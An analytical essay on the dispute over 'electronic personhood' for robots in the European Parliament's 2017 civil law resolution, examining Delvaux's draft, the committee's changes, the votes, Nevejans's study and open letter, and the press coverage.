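# Nathalie Nevejans, Mady Delvaux and the dispute over electronic personhood for robots

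## What the European Parliament asked for, 2015 to February 2017

The European Parliament used the term "electronic person" for a robot with its own legal status, which could itself owe compensation for damage. In February 2017 the Parliament asked the European Commission, which proposes EU laws, to study that status as one of several ways of dealing with the harm that self-learning machines may do. Mady Delvaux, a socialist member from Luxembourg, had written the text as rapporteur, the member who drafts a committee's report and steers it to a vote. Nathalie Nevejans, a French law professor, had advised against the idea in a 2016 study for the Parliament. She organised an open letter against it in April 2018, and Delvaux replied that the letter was based on a misreading of the text.

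Legal personality, or legal personhood, is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Human beings have it, and so do companies. A haulage company can own a lorry, sign a lease and sue a customer who does not pay. If its lorry hits a cyclist, the cyclist can sue the company, and any damages come out of the company's money, normally not the shareholders'. Lawmakers gave companies this capacity because it was useful, not because they thought companies had minds, and they withheld many of the rights that human beings have, such as the rights to marry and vote. A robot, by contrast, is property. It has no money of its own, and no court can order it to pay damages.

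### The gap in liability law

The Parliament's legal affairs committee set up a working group on robotics and artificial intelligence on 20 January 2015, with members from the committees for industry, the internal market and employment. The group's work led to a draft report, *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, dated 31 May 2016. In it, Delvaux (2016) argued that existing law would fail some of the people robots injure.

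For example, a delivery robot that learns its routes from experience might start cutting across a cycle lane and knock somebody down. The victim could sue the owner for negligence, but would have to show that the owner could have foreseen and avoided the accident, and the owner may never have known about the new route. Or the victim could sue the maker under the Product Liability Directive of 1985, which requires no proof of fault but does require proof of the damage, of a defect in the product and of the causal link between them. The maker would answer that the robot had no defect when it left the factory and learned the route later.

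Members of the European Parliament set out this reasoning in the recitals (the lettered reasons that open a resolution) of *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). In recital AB they wrote that the more autonomous a robot is, the less the law can treat it as a simple tool of its maker, operator, owner or user. Recital AI concerns robots that learn from their own experience and so behave with "a certain degree of unpredictability". In recital AG they applied the same concern to contracts, since a machine may choose whom to deal with, negotiate the terms and conclude the contract. They concluded in recital AF that once a robot can make autonomous decisions, "the traditional rules will not suffice", because nobody could use them to identify who must pay.

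That conclusion is stronger than the rest of the recitals support. In recital AD the same members accepted that makers, operators, owners or users could be strictly liable for what a robot does. Strict liability requires proof of damage and its cause but not of fault, so a victim who can rely on it need not prove that anyone foresaw the robot's new route. In recital AE they accepted that product liability and the rules on harmful use already apply to robots. Claims that depend on fault do face a real difficulty, as do product claims where the defect is hard to prove. But that difficulty does not show that a new kind of legal person is needed, and the recitals contain no argument that it is.

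### What the resolution could do

In paragraph 65 of the resolution, which is not law, the Parliament used Article 225 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union to ask the Commission to propose a directive on civil law rules on robotics. The Commission could decline if it gave its reasons, according to a Parliament press release that appears in EU Reporter's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017). Had the Commission agreed, it would still have had to draft the directive, and the Parliament and the governments of the member states would have had to pass it.

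Members attached an annex on what the liability directive they requested should contain. They wanted a common definition of smart robots, a register of advanced ones, compulsory insurance, and a fund for cases where no insurance cover exists. Electronic persons appear only in paragraph 59, which lists options for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" in its impact assessment, the study of likely effects that it carries out before proposing a law. Neither this annex nor the one to Delvaux's draft mentions them.

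### From the draft to the adopted text

Five of the six options in paragraph 59 are about money. Option (a) is compulsory insurance, modelled on car insurance, which producers or owners of robots would buy. Delvaux had proposed it without qualification, but the committee limited it to categories of robot for which it is "relevant and necessary".

Option (b) is a compensation fund, money that makers, owners or users set aside to pay victims when insurance does not. In Delvaux's draft, where it is numbered 31(b), the fund's primary goal was to pay victims, but it would also allow financial operations "in the interests of the robot": investments, donations, and payments to robots for their services. The committee removed these operations but left half a sentence behind, so in the adopted text the fund would "not only" guarantee compensation, and no "but also" follows.

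Under option (c), the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user would have limited liability in return for paying into a fund or jointly taking out insurance. In the draft, victims could claim for damage to property only up to what the robot's fund held, while claims for other kinds of damage had no ceiling. Option (d) leaves the Commission to choose between one general fund for all smart autonomous robots and a fund for each category, and between a one-off fee when a robot goes on the market and contributions throughout its life. Option (e) would give each robot a registration number in an EU register, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up its fund, the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for damage to property. Those limits are left over from the ceiling that the committee had removed from option (c).

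The later dispute was over option (f) of paragraph 59. In Delvaux's draft, where it was paragraph 31(f), the most sophisticated autonomous robots would become electronic persons "with specific rights and obligations", including the obligation to make good any damage they caused. The adopted version doesn't mention rights and describes electronic persons only as "responsible for making good any damage they may cause". It also defers the idea to "the long run" and adds "possibly" before the suggestion of applying electronic personality wherever robots decide autonomously or deal independently with third parties.

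Together, the draft options come close to describing a small limited company. The robot would have had an entry in a register, a fund, earnings from its own work, and a cap on part of what anyone could claim. The committee's cuts removed the earnings and left a duty to pay compensation as the only thing defining an electronic person. It is unclear how much this changed in substance. An entity that owes compensation presumably needs the right to own the money it pays with, and members neither listed the rights that an electronic person would need nor ruled any out.

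The committee made similar changes to the recitals. In draft recital S, Delvaux had called for rules on how a machine can be held "partly or entirely" responsible for its acts, and had said the question of a legal status for robots was increasingly urgent. In recital AB, which replaced it, the committee asked only whether the ordinary rules are sufficient or whether new ones should clarify the liability of "various actors". In draft recital T, Delvaux had asked whether robots are natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects, or whether they need a new category with its own rules on "the attribution of rights and duties". In recital AC, the committee kept the question about a new category but dropped the reference to rights and duties.

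The committee also made a smaller edit, replacing Delvaux's phrase "robots' liability" with civil liability for damage *caused by* robots in the paragraphs that became 49 and 52. The new wording leaves open who is liable, whereas Delvaux's suggests that the robot is. The annex still refers to "the liability of robots".

The committee also altered two more paragraphs, on who should pay in the near future. Delvaux's draft paragraph 27 would have made strict liability the rule. Paragraph 53 leaves the Commission to choose between strict liability and a risk-management approach after an in-depth evaluation. The risk-management approach places liability on the person best able to reduce the risk and deal with its effects. Either approach could work without making robots electronic persons.

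The committee's other change, in what became paragraph 56, nearly reversed Delvaux's proposal. She had proposed that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, "the lower other parties' responsibility should be". On that principle, humans become less responsible as machines improve, which would give a rapporteur who held it a reason to assign the responsibility elsewhere. The committee changed the ending so that the greater a robot's autonomy or capacity to learn, and the longer its training, the greater the responsibility of its trainer. It also added that "at least at the present stage" a human, and not a robot, must bear the responsibility.

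Paragraph 52, almost unchanged from the draft, is relevant to the fear that giving robots legal status would leave victims undercompensated. In it, Parliament said that whatever solution the Commission chose, the future law should not restrict the type or extent of damages, or the forms of compensation, merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. A pedestrian with a broken leg would have the same claim against whoever had to pay, whether a human or a machine had been driving. The paragraph does not cover property damage, for which Delvaux's draft had allowed a ceiling.

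### The votes

The legal affairs committee adopted the report on 12 January 2017 by 17 votes to 2, with 2 abstentions. *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (Delvaux, 2017) presented the committee's version on 27 January. The full Parliament adopted its paragraph 59(f) word for word three weeks later, so it was the committee that softened the paragraph. Parliament cut other parts of the report.

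Members debated the report in Strasbourg on 15 February. Delvaux began by saying that robots are not human beings and ruled out treating them as human, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*. Kaja Kallas, an Estonian liberal who had written the industry committee's opinion on the draft, objected to both electronic personality and strict liability. She argued that people could not be active and empowered "if we shift all the responsibility onto robots or manufacturers" when something goes wrong. Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, replied for the Commission that several EU laws already applied to robots, and that the Commission was consulting on liability for autonomous systems and evaluating the Product Liability Directive in light of new technology. In the magazine's account, Moedas did not address electronic persons.

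The next day the European Parliament voted narrowly to keep 59(f), according to the Polish edition of its official minutes, *Protokół posiedzenia w dniu 16 lutego 2017 r* (2017). A group of more than 38 members and the Eurosceptic EFDD group had each tabled an amendment to delete the paragraph, and the Parliament rejected deletion by 313 votes to 285, with 20 abstentions. If fifteen members had changed sides, there would have been no electronic persons in the resolution and probably no open letter. Members approved recital AC, on the general question of whether the law needs a new category for robots, by a much wider margin of 433 to 170. They also voted separately to keep the words "at least at the present stage" in paragraph 56, which would have contradicted 59(f) without them.

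The Parliament did remove other parts of the report. It struck out a seventh option, 59(g), on collective compensation claims by consumers against manufacturers, a recital that raised the idea of a tax on robots' work, and a call for debate on a general basic income. Agence Europe's *European Parliament rejects idea of basic universal income* reported that Delvaux was bitter about the result and blamed "the coalition of the right, which refuses an open debate".

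The final vote was 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, according to the minutes, which list members by name because it was a roll call. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, and the Parliament's press release give the same figures. The European Parliament's online summary of the procedure, *Civil law rules on robotics*, instead gives 451 to 138, with 20 abstentions. In the minutes, that result appears two lines above the final vote and belongs to a vote on whether to keep the word "strictly" in recital AD's passage on liability. Whoever wrote the summary seems to have copied the wrong line.

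Neither figure measures support for electronic persons, because members were voting on 68 paragraphs and an annex. The opponents also had little in common. According to the roll call in the European Parliament's minutes, the 123 included 43 members of the liberal group, 29 of the far-right ENF and 23 of the left-wing GUE/NGL. The closest measure of support for 59(f) is the vote on deleting it, which its defenders won by 28 votes.

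## Nevejans's case against electronic persons, 2016 to April 2018

Four months before the Parliament voted, an expert study advised its legal affairs committee to drop electronic persons. The committee had commissioned the study, *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics* (Nevejans, 2016), from Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois in northern France who was finishing a 1,232-page treatise on the law and ethics of civil robotics. She completed the study in October 2016, working from Delvaux's draft report of 31 May. Some of the wording she attacked, such as the "specific rights and obligations" of electronic persons, did not appear in the resolution.

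Nevejans liked much of the draft. She found the proposal for strict liability "very interesting", and she gave "full support" to the rule that victims should not receive less compensation because a machine had hurt them. But she called legal personality for robots "as unhelpful as it is inappropriate".

That is the official English translation, which shifted her meaning in places. The French original, the European Parliament's *Règles européennes de droit civil en robotique* (2016), calls the idea useless (*inutile*), where the English calls it only unhelpful. But the English makes Delvaux's proposal sound firmer than Nevejans had described it. It says the motion "proposes creating" a new category of person, where the French says it "possibly" contemplates one (*envisage éventuellement*).

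### A human behind the robot, or nobody

Nevejans began with two reasons lawmakers might have for giving legal personality to something that is not human. The first is that it resembles humans. People who want legal personality for animals, for example, point out that some animals are conscious and can suffer. Delvaux had not relied on this reason, since her draft did not require a robot to be conscious to have the status. The second reason is practical, to let an entity take part in legal life, as the law already does for companies.

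Nevejans argued that the precedent of companies does not apply to robots. Human beings have legal personality because they are human, whereas a company has it by a legal fiction and can sign or sue only because a human being acts for it. Without that human being, the company is "a mere empty shell". If a human being also acted for a robot that had become an electronic person, the robot's personality would be the same kind of fiction, and legislators would have built an elaborate mechanism for a "pointless result". If nobody acted for it, the robot itself would have to act in law. She thought this impossible for a machine without consciousness, feelings, thoughts or a will of its own, and she did not expect that to change within the 10 to 15 years that the draft was meant to cover.

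Nevejans believed Delvaux was moving toward the idea of a robot that acts alone. She cited the end of paragraph 31(f), on robots that make autonomous decisions, and recital S, on holding a machine responsible for its acts. She inferred from these that once nobody else controls a robot, the robot "becomes the actor itself".

On Nevejans's account, a legal person need not be conscious, because companies are legal persons and have no consciousness. She requires consciousness only of something that acts in law without a human representative. That requirement rests on a view of what it means to act and on a factual claim about the robots of 2016.

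In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Ugo Pagallo, a law professor in Turin, distinguished full legal personhood, which includes constitutional rights, from legal agency, a restricted status in contracts and business law. A Roman slave was not a legal person, but could trade with a *peculium*, a sum set aside by the head of the household, and was to some degree accountable in business. The European Union existed for almost two decades without legal personality. Pagallo rejected full personhood for robots in the foreseeable future. He saw legal agency as a question of efficient transactions, regardless of whether the agent is conscious, and he complained that the Parliament had not made clear which of these statuses it meant.

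His examples don't quite answer Nevejans. They show that lawmakers can grant some legal capacities without others, but both involve human beings who make decisions. Roman slaves were conscious and had wills of their own, and the European Union acts through its officials. The better reply is that Delvaux's scheme did not require robots to decide anything. To owe compensation, a robot would need only money and somebody to answer the claim on its behalf.

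That leaves a robot with a human representative, which Nevejans dismissed in two sentences. Her premise about companies is correct, but it doesn't show that the arrangement would be "pointless". A haulage company also acts only through human beings, and it is still useful to an injured cyclist who needs somebody with money to sue. She could fairly have objected that the draft named nobody to act for the robot as directors act for a company. If the owner did so, he or she might be defending a fund that he or she had paid into. But this is a design problem of a kind that lawmakers already solve for companies.

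Her conclusion could instead rest on a separate claim that she added almost as an afterthought: insurance, perhaps with a compensation fund, would be "far more effective" at compensating victims. If these would do everything an electronic person could do, then the electronic person is pointless, whoever represents it. The comparison with insurance therefore matters more than the dilemma, but she gave no evidence for that comparison.

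### Unwanted rights and blurred boundaries

Nevejans also thought that legal personality would bring rights that nobody wanted robots to have. Delvaux's draft had mentioned rights and duties in recital T and payments to robots in paragraph 31(b). Nevejans asked whether a robot would then have a right to life (not to be destroyed), dignity, equality with human beings, retirement or pay. A robot working in a hostile environment might refuse to cross a dangerous zone. A farm robot might demand leave, and a care robot might want a salary before it looked after an elderly person. She argued that nobody would buy such machines, so the rights could destroy the market for robots.

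This assumes that a legal person must have the full set of rights. Companies are legal persons, yet Pagallo observes that most companies in the EU have no privacy rights of their own and no political rights such as freedom of speech. In 2019, a contributor to the University of Oxford Faculty of Law blogs proposed partial legal capacity (*Teilrechtsfähigkeit*) for autonomous systems. Of the rights on Nevejans's list, only pay had any basis in the draft. Her examples also assume robots with wishes, though by her own account no such robots exist. Still, Delvaux had written "specific rights" without saying which ones, so a legal adviser was entitled to ask.

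Elsewhere in the study Nevejans accepted that if people ever recognised a machine as conscious, they would have to respect its basic rights. This prospect alarmed her so much that she wanted strict regulation of any research that might lead to it. So her case against rights for robots depends on their not being conscious.

Nevejans's last objection was to the word "person". She argued that applying it to a lifeless tool would risk "tearing down the boundaries between man and machine" and might eventually demote human beings to the rank of machines. It could also revive an old Western fear of artificial creatures, which she traced back to the legend of the Golem. Companies have long been legal persons without any obvious harm to human dignity. But people can grow attached to robots in a way they don't to companies, and Nevejans cited reports of American soldiers becoming so fond of military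 robots that researchers worried they might risk their lives for one. This objection concerns public attitudes rather than liability, and legislators could probably meet a good part of it by choosing a more neutral term.

### Who should pay instead

Paragraphs 31(a) to (e) of Delvaux's draft already listed the insurance and the fund that Nevejans preferred. In effect, Nevejans kept the financial options and rejected the last one, electronic personhood. But liability insurance normally pays only when somebody is liable, so insurance alone cannot settle who is liable for a robot that has taught itself something dangerous. Nevejans acknowledged this problem, writing that autonomous robots would bring "further unprecedented difficulties" because it may be harder to find the cause of the damage when a robot learns by itself.

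Her answer was to allocate liability among people according to where the harm began:

| Source of the damage | Who should be liable, according to Nevejans |
|---|---|
| An application written for a robot with open-source software | Whoever programmed the application |
| An error in design or production, such as a faulty algorithm | The designer or producer |
| The robot's use, or its learning while in use | The user or owner |
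| Teaching by a series of customers who hired the robot | The firm that hired it out, unless there is evidence to the contrary |

Under this scheme, a pedestrian hit by a delivery robot that had learned a bad route would claim against the robot's user or owner. Nevejans also wanted to ban the phrase "robots' liability" and refer instead to liability *for* robots. The committee made nearly the same change in two paragraphs, though not necessarily because of her.

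Nevejans also warned against special liability rules for autonomous robots alone. The parties would argue over whether a given machine met the definition, and the court would need an expert before it could choose the applicable law. She did not direct this objection at electronic persons, but it applies to them at least as strongly, since the status was for "the most sophisticated" robots and somebody would have to decide which those were.

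In *Les problèmes juridiques posés par la robotique et l'IA*, her slides for a conference in Caen in July 2017, Nevejans (2017) went further in defending existing law. She pointed to product liability for makers and, for users, to the French rule on damage done by things, which can make the person who has control of a thing liable for the harm it does even if that person was not at fault. Not every European country has so general a rule, so a French lawyer has less reason than many others to see a gap in liability law.

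In the slides, Nevejans also made a new argument about unpredictability. She reasoned that if a robot's behaviour breaks completely with its original programming, the robot has a design defect and its maker is liable for a defective product. She added that human beings must always be able to control even an autonomous robot. Her argument is a good reply to a maker who says the robot was sound when it left the factory, because the design that let it depart from its programming was already there. But it doesn't cover every case she needed it to. A delivery robot that learns to cut across a cycle lane has not broken with its programming, because it was built to find faster routes. A court might still call that a defect, but the victim would have to prove it.

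Nevejans supported her case by quoting *Artificial Intelligence* (2017), an opinion dated 31 May 2017 from the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which advises the EU institutions on behalf of employers, workers and other groups. The opinion's rapporteur was Catelijne Muller, a Dutch member of the workers' group, according to Robohub's *Livestream committee to take stance in the European debate on artificial intelligence*. In the passage on Nevejans's slide, the members opposed any form of legal personality for robots or AI because of the moral hazard, the temptation to take more risk when somebody else bears the consequences. If liability passed from the maker to the robot, the maker would have less reason to prevent harm. In a later position paper, the EESC (2019) wrote that legal personality would "hollow out the preventive remedial effect of liability law".

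This objection is stronger than Nevejans's dilemma because it applies even if electronic persons are a coherent idea. Its strength depends on who would pay into the robot's fund, and how much. The EESC's members also rejected the comparison with limited companies, on the ground that a natural person is always responsible in the end. That is true if it means that some human being makes the decisions, but usually false if it means that some human being pays, because limited liability exists to protect shareholders from having to pay.

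In the conclusion to her slides, Nevejans still recommended a fund or special insurance for autonomous robots, but now added that insurance could not replace the maker's central role in safety. She also said that the maker's responsibility, or "at least" its moral responsibility, might have to grow.

### The open letter

By early 2018 the Commission was drafting its first communication on AI and robotics, and Nevejans feared that it might include legal personality for robots. In *Robotics and AI Open Letter to the European Commission*, Nevejans (2018) asked colleagues to sign a letter against "this drift". She told them she had modelled it on Elon Musk's letter, presumably the one on autonomous weapons that Musk and other industry leaders sent to a United Nations conference in 2017. Nevejans's letter was addressed to recipients including the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, according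 to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*.

UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* reproduces the short text in full. The signatories begin by supporting EU rules on robotics and AI, for both safety and innovation. They want legislators to weigh social, psychological and ethical effects as well as economic and legal ones, "without haste or bias". They then argue that paragraph 59(f) is justified by a mistaken belief that liability for damage by self-learning robots would be impossible to prove.

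They trace that belief to three errors, which Gizmodo Australia quotes in the original English: an "overvaluation" of what even the best robots can do, a "superficial understanding" of how they learn and how unpredictable they are, and a picture of robots distorted by science fiction and "a few recent sensational press announcements". They give no examples, but one likely candidate is Sophia, a humanoid robot that had been granted Saudi citizenship in October 2017. They also don't repeat Nevejans's 2016 admission that learning robots could make the cause of damage harder to establish. Kate Darling, a robot ethicist who had no part in the letter, gave Gizmodo a more concrete reason to doubt that unpredictability is a new problem. She pointed out that a cat makes autonomous decisions too, and nobody holds the cat legally responsible.

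The legal part of the letter rejects every model on which lawmakers might base the new status.

The signatories first argue against modelling the status on that of a natural person. A robot would then hold human rights, such as the rights to dignity, integrity, pay and citizenship, which they say would contradict the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and the European Convention on Human Rights. They don't explain how. The sociologist James Hughes told Gizmodo that the argument was "circular and nonsensical", since it amounts to saying that human rights for robots would violate human rights. He added that if the point is that robots' rights might conflict with those of humans, the same is true of all rights. The adopted paragraph 59(f) mentions no rights, so this model was hardly being proposed anyway.

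The signatories object to the company as a model because a company has human beings who represent it and run it, whereas a robot has none. A robot's fund could in principle be set up as a trust, an arrangement familiar in English law in which a trustee holds and manages property for somebody else's benefit. The signatories answer that trusts are very complex and would not settle the question of liability, and that the human trustee would still be responsible in the last resort.

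The signatories reject the company model because a robot has no human being behind it, and the trust model because the robot would then have one. This repeats the dilemma in the 2016 study, spread over two paragraphs, and has the same weakness. Robots do not come with representatives, but neither do companies until the law requires them to have some. The objection to the company model also fits poorly with the rest of the letter, where the signatories are confident that courts can find a human being to hold liable for what a robot does. If courts can do that, it is hard to see why lawmakers could not appoint a human being to represent the robot.

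The letter's requests are much vaguer than its objections. The signatories ask the EU to promote the robotics and AI industry while limiting risks to health and safety, to make the protection of users and third parties central to its rules, and to create a workable framework for innovation. They do not ask for the insurance or the fund that Nevejans had recommended.

Cuddy (2018), in *Robot rights violate human rights, experts warn EU*, quotes a harsher sentence, that the status would be "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". The text printed in UP' Magazine does not include this sentence, so more than one version may have circulated.

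### Who signed, and why

The signatories came from robotics and AI research, industry, law, ethics, medicine and politics. The best known included Noel Sharkey of the Foundation for Responsible Robotics and Raja Chatila, a former president of the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society, a professional body for engineers. Organisations could also sign, and Homo Digitalis, a Greek digital rights group, did so through its president, Elpida Vamvaka.

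Press reports give different totals because the letter stayed open for signature on its own website. Nevejans had more than 100 signatures before she sent it. It had 156 when it was published, which goTech Awards' *Calls to halt 'electronic personhood' for robots* (2018) dates to 5 April. Gizmodo reports that these signatories came from 14 countries. UP' Magazine counted 220, apparently in late April, and the RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018) gives 257 by 8 June. The opposition was therefore broad, but the share of experts who held the view is unknown because nobody counted those who had read the letter and declined to sign.

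Not everyone who signed had the same reasons as Nevejans. Sanja Dogramadzi, who works on medical robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, thought that the creators of AI are solely responsible for what it does. According to TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018), she signed because she wanted governing principles for AI "rather than give AI a legal status".

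The RENFORCE post is by a signatory who made up their mind at a seminar at Utrecht University on 28 May 2018, weeks after the letter had become news. One speaker there, Sybe de Vries, doubted that the EU had the power to grant robots legal personality, an objection that Nevejans's letter does not make. The blogger also objected to the Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to take and carry out decisions free of external control or influence. The blogger argued that by a loose enough standard even the Game of Life, a computer simulation that follows a few fixed rules, takes decisions, and that no robot is wholly free of outside influence, because somebody has to build it. The post also argues that responsibility and damage are bound up with human feeling and pain, and are not easy to transfer to machines. The blogger thought safety rules more urgent, above all for autonomous weapons.

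Yet the post's conclusion is milder than the letter. The blogger argued only that the Parliament should have drafted paragraph 59(f) more cautiously and after "much more thorough studies on robotics", not that every possible status for robots is inappropriate.

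## Delvaux's reply and the press coverage of April 2018

Janosch Delcker reported on the open letter for Politico Europe, a news outlet based in Brussels, on 11 April 2018. Nevejans told him that legal personality for robots would erase their manufacturers' responsibility. Noel Sharkey went further and accused manufacturers of seeking it to escape that responsibility, an accusation the letter does not make. Delvaux told Delcker that she was unsure whether electronic personhood was a good idea but wanted every option studied.

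### "Robot rights" in the headlines

Other outlets did not include Delvaux's side. WKBW, a Buffalo, New York, television station, carried a syndicated report under a headline against Europe granting robots rights. The report described electronic personhood as a proposal the Commission was considering and noted that Delvaux "was not immediately available to comment". For Euronews, Cuddy wrote of "plans to grant robots legal status", under the headline about robot rights violating human rights, and did not mention that the Parliament had asked only for a study.

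The signatories had objected that one possible model for the new status, that of a natural person, would give robots human rights. The headlines presented robot rights as the proposal itself.

Some journalists had overstated the proposal long before the letter. In January 2017, after the legal affairs committee's vote, The Independent's *EU to vote on declaring robots to be 'electronic persons'* reported that members had "voted to propose granting legal status to robots". It added that the members wanted legislation on how machines can be held responsible for their acts and considered current rules "insufficient". Both points come from recital S of Delvaux's 2016 draft, but the committee had replaced that recital with milder wording in the version it adopted.

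A more careful summary was available in FIAMC's *Robots*, which appears to reproduce the Parliament's own press release on that vote. It reports members as saying that the possibility of creating the status "should also be considered" in the long term.

### Delvaux's press release and interview

Delvaux answered the letter in a press release on Friday 13 April. In *Mady Delvaux says European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights*, Hansens reported for Agence Europe that Delvaux said the Parliament had never intended to give robots such rights. It had asked the Commission to study the implications of a legal status but had not called for one. She herself preferred the risk-management approach in paragraph 53. She also said that the experts, by then 162, had read only part of her report. This surprised her especially because some of them had apparently contributed to the work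 behind it.

Hansens's retelling of this correction contains a small error. In the English version of his opening sentence, he writes that the Parliament asked the Commission to analyse "the consequences of such rights", meaning human rights for robots, but paragraph 59 does not mention human rights.

In Hansens's account, Delvaux did not respond to the signatories' main claim, that lawmakers were wrong to think liability for damage by self-learning robots was impossible to prove. She came closer to addressing it in an interview published on 19 April, Leaders League's *Mady Delvaux-Stehres (European Parliament)* (2018). She presented "e-personality" as a remedy for accidents in which the robot is so autonomous that "no one can be held liable". A fund raised through the robot's legal personality would compensate the victim. She credited the idea to several experts, including Andrea Bertolini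 and Alain Bensoussan.

Delvaux and the signatories disagreed about whether there are accidents for which nobody can be held legally liable. She gave no example of one in the interview, and the signatories' letter gave no example of how a court would deal with a hard case. Her preferred rule would remove most of the problem by making the person best placed to prevent a risk liable for it, even when nobody was careless. The victim might still be unable to identify that person, or that person might be unable to pay. She recommended compulsory insurance for victims who might otherwise go unpaid.

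Delvaux mentioned two criticisms of e-personality to Leaders League. She dismissed the first, that a robot would be treated like a human being, as a misunderstanding of the legal concept. The second came from consumer associations and experts, who feared that companies would no longer answer for their products and "might be tempted to take bigger risks". Delvaux neither endorsed nor disputed this view. In her next answer she named risk management as her favourite option "so far".

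Delvaux seemed more frustrated with the Commission than with her critics. She had wanted it to propose a law before the Parliament's term ended in 2019, but expected only an announcement on 25 April. A public argument about the least urgent of six options was a distraction from that goal.

### What Delvaux had said earlier

Delvaux's 2018 account mostly matches what she had been saying since 2016. In July 2016 Yueh-Hsuan Weng, who researches the law of robotics, asked her why intelligent robots needed a new legal status. She replied that robots would increasingly make their own decisions, which raised the question of whether an owner should still be liable for the damage (Weng 2016, *A European perspective on robot law*). She said e-personality "could be a possible way forward", at least for robots that learn by themselves. But she thought lawmakers should first deal with more imminent problems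 such as self-driving cars and drones, and e-personality could follow "later, in a second step".

She gave a similar answer in January 2017, on the day of the committee vote. In EU Reporter's *Rise of the #robots*, she described a limited e-personality, "at least where compensation is concerned", as one option for the Commission to study. She said it would resemble the status of companies and was "not for tomorrow". In the French version of the interview, the European Parliament's *Mady Delvaux : « Un cadre légal en matière de robotique est nécessaire »* (2017), she says this solution would take time to appear.

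A month later, Delvaux did not mention electronic persons in her opening speech to the plenary debate. According to the verbatim record, the European Parliament's *A robotikára vonatkozó polgári jogi szabályok (vita)* (2017), she presented strict liability and risk management as two possible answers to the question of liability. She told members that the most important thing was for somebody to compensate for the damage.

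Delvaux's preference for risk management is harder to find before 2018. Her press release cited paragraph 53, but in that paragraph the Parliament left the Commission to choose between risk management and strict liability. In her own draft, Delvaux had made strict liability the rule. In Recital P, she suggested strict liability "based on who is best placed to insure" as a starting point and did not mention risk management.

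Delvaux may have changed her mind, but the change could be smaller than it looks from the terms she used. In the January 2017 interview with EU Reporter, she said that under strict liability the manufacturer should pay, because it is best placed to limit the damage. The alternative, which she then called a risk assessment approach, meant testing robots beforehand and sharing the cost of compensation among everyone involved. By April 2018 she was using "risk management" for a rule that places liability on whoever was best placed to prevent the risk, which is close to her earlier reason for strict liability. Under both strict liability and this later rule, a cyclist injured by a delivery robot would often claim against its maker.

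Delvaux was warmer toward electronic persons in 2016 than she was two years later. She had once drafted a version with "specific rights and obligations", which a reader of only her 2018 interviews would not guess. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports that she meant to start a discussion about liability rather than present e-personhood as the best solution. That fits her interviews, but it repeats her own explanation and isn't independent evidence of her intent.

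### Whether the Parliament proposed the status

Delvaux was right about the wording. In paragraph 59, the European Parliament asked the Commission to study the implications of "all possible legal solutions", and listed electronic persons among them. Even her stronger draft had asked the Commission only to "explore the implications" of the same list.

The annex to the resolution also supports her reading. In it, members repeated the options from paragraph 59 that they wanted in the law (insurance and a fund) and left out electronic persons.

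Nevejans had already answered this defence in her slides for the Caen conference in July 2017. She quoted Delvaux as saying that nothing in the report requires legal personality for robots, and replied that many elements nevertheless "seem to encourage this path" (*semblent encourager cette voie*). She quoted two of them in full. One was recital AC, in which members wrote that robots' autonomy raises the question of whether the law needs a new category for them. The other was paragraph 59(f), together with the opening words about examining every solution.

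"Encourage" is weaker than "propose", and fairer. Recital AC contains an unanswered question, so it does not support her much. She could have relied more on recital AF, where members wrote that the traditional rules would not suffice for robots that decide autonomously. A reader who accepts that premise will look for something new in the list of options, and electronic personhood is the newest. Members who tried to delete 59(f) presumably also thought that naming the idea would promote it.

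Members of the European Parliament disagreed about what they were voting on. According to the record of the debate, Dita Charanzová, a Czech liberal, told colleagues, "We must reject that we are creating 'electronic persons'". She called the idea "pure science fiction", more than a year before a similar complaint appeared in the open letter. Therese Comodini Cachia, speaking for the centre-right EPP group, took the text to be the start of a debate about possible solutions. She considered it prescriptive on only one point, that robots are not human. Charanzová had written the internal market committee's opinion and almost certainly knew the file well, so the view that the text would create electronic persons was not confined to outsiders or people who had only seen the headlines.

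By early 2018 Nevejans had moved closer to that stronger reading. In her call for signatures, she described the resolution as "proposing the adoption of the legal personality of robots", though only "as a possible remedy". The version that Nevejans (2018) posted on the website of SIdO, a technology trade show in Lyon, quotes paragraph 59(f) below her signature, but starts at "Creating a specific legal status for robots in the long run" and omits the request to explore, analyse and consider. Her slides show that she knew those words. A colleague who read only the call could easily have taken the paragraph for a recommendation.

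Supporters of the status exaggerated in the same direction. Alain Bensoussan's law firm, Lexing, favoured legal personality for robots. In March 2017, a month after the Parliament had adopted a text that mentions no rights, Lexing (2017) still described electronic persons as having "rights and duties" (*droits et devoirs*). Lexing's *Pour ou contre un statut juridique pour les robots?* (2018) says that the resolution "pushes for the creation" of the status (*pousse à la création*) and attributes the proposal to grant it to the Commission, which had made none. Hostility to the idea therefore cannot explain the misreading. Both sides had reason to treat a possible subject of study as a plan, since a plan is more worth praising or attacking.

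### The French wording

Some of the disagreement might come from translation. Option (f) is "a specific legal status for robots" in English, but *une personnalité juridique spécifique aux robots* (a legal personality specific to robots) in the French version, the European Parliament's *Règles de droit civil sur la robotique* (2017).

The French wording is more definite. Lawmakers could give robots a legal status without making them persons, for example by treating them as a special category of property with its own register and insurance rules. The owner of a delivery robot would then have extra duties, but the robot would have none. Legal personality rules out this arrangement because a legal person can hold duties itself.

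The rest of the sentence is also a little stronger in French. In English, the Parliament suggests "possibly applying electronic personality to cases where" robots decide autonomously. In French, it would be conceivable to confer electronic personality on *tout robot*, any robot, that does so. The English text describes electronic persons as "responsible for making good any damage", while the French refers to *personnes électroniques responsables*, responsible electronic persons, who must repair damage to third parties. A French reader could more easily understand responsibility as a general quality of these robots, and not just a duty to pay.

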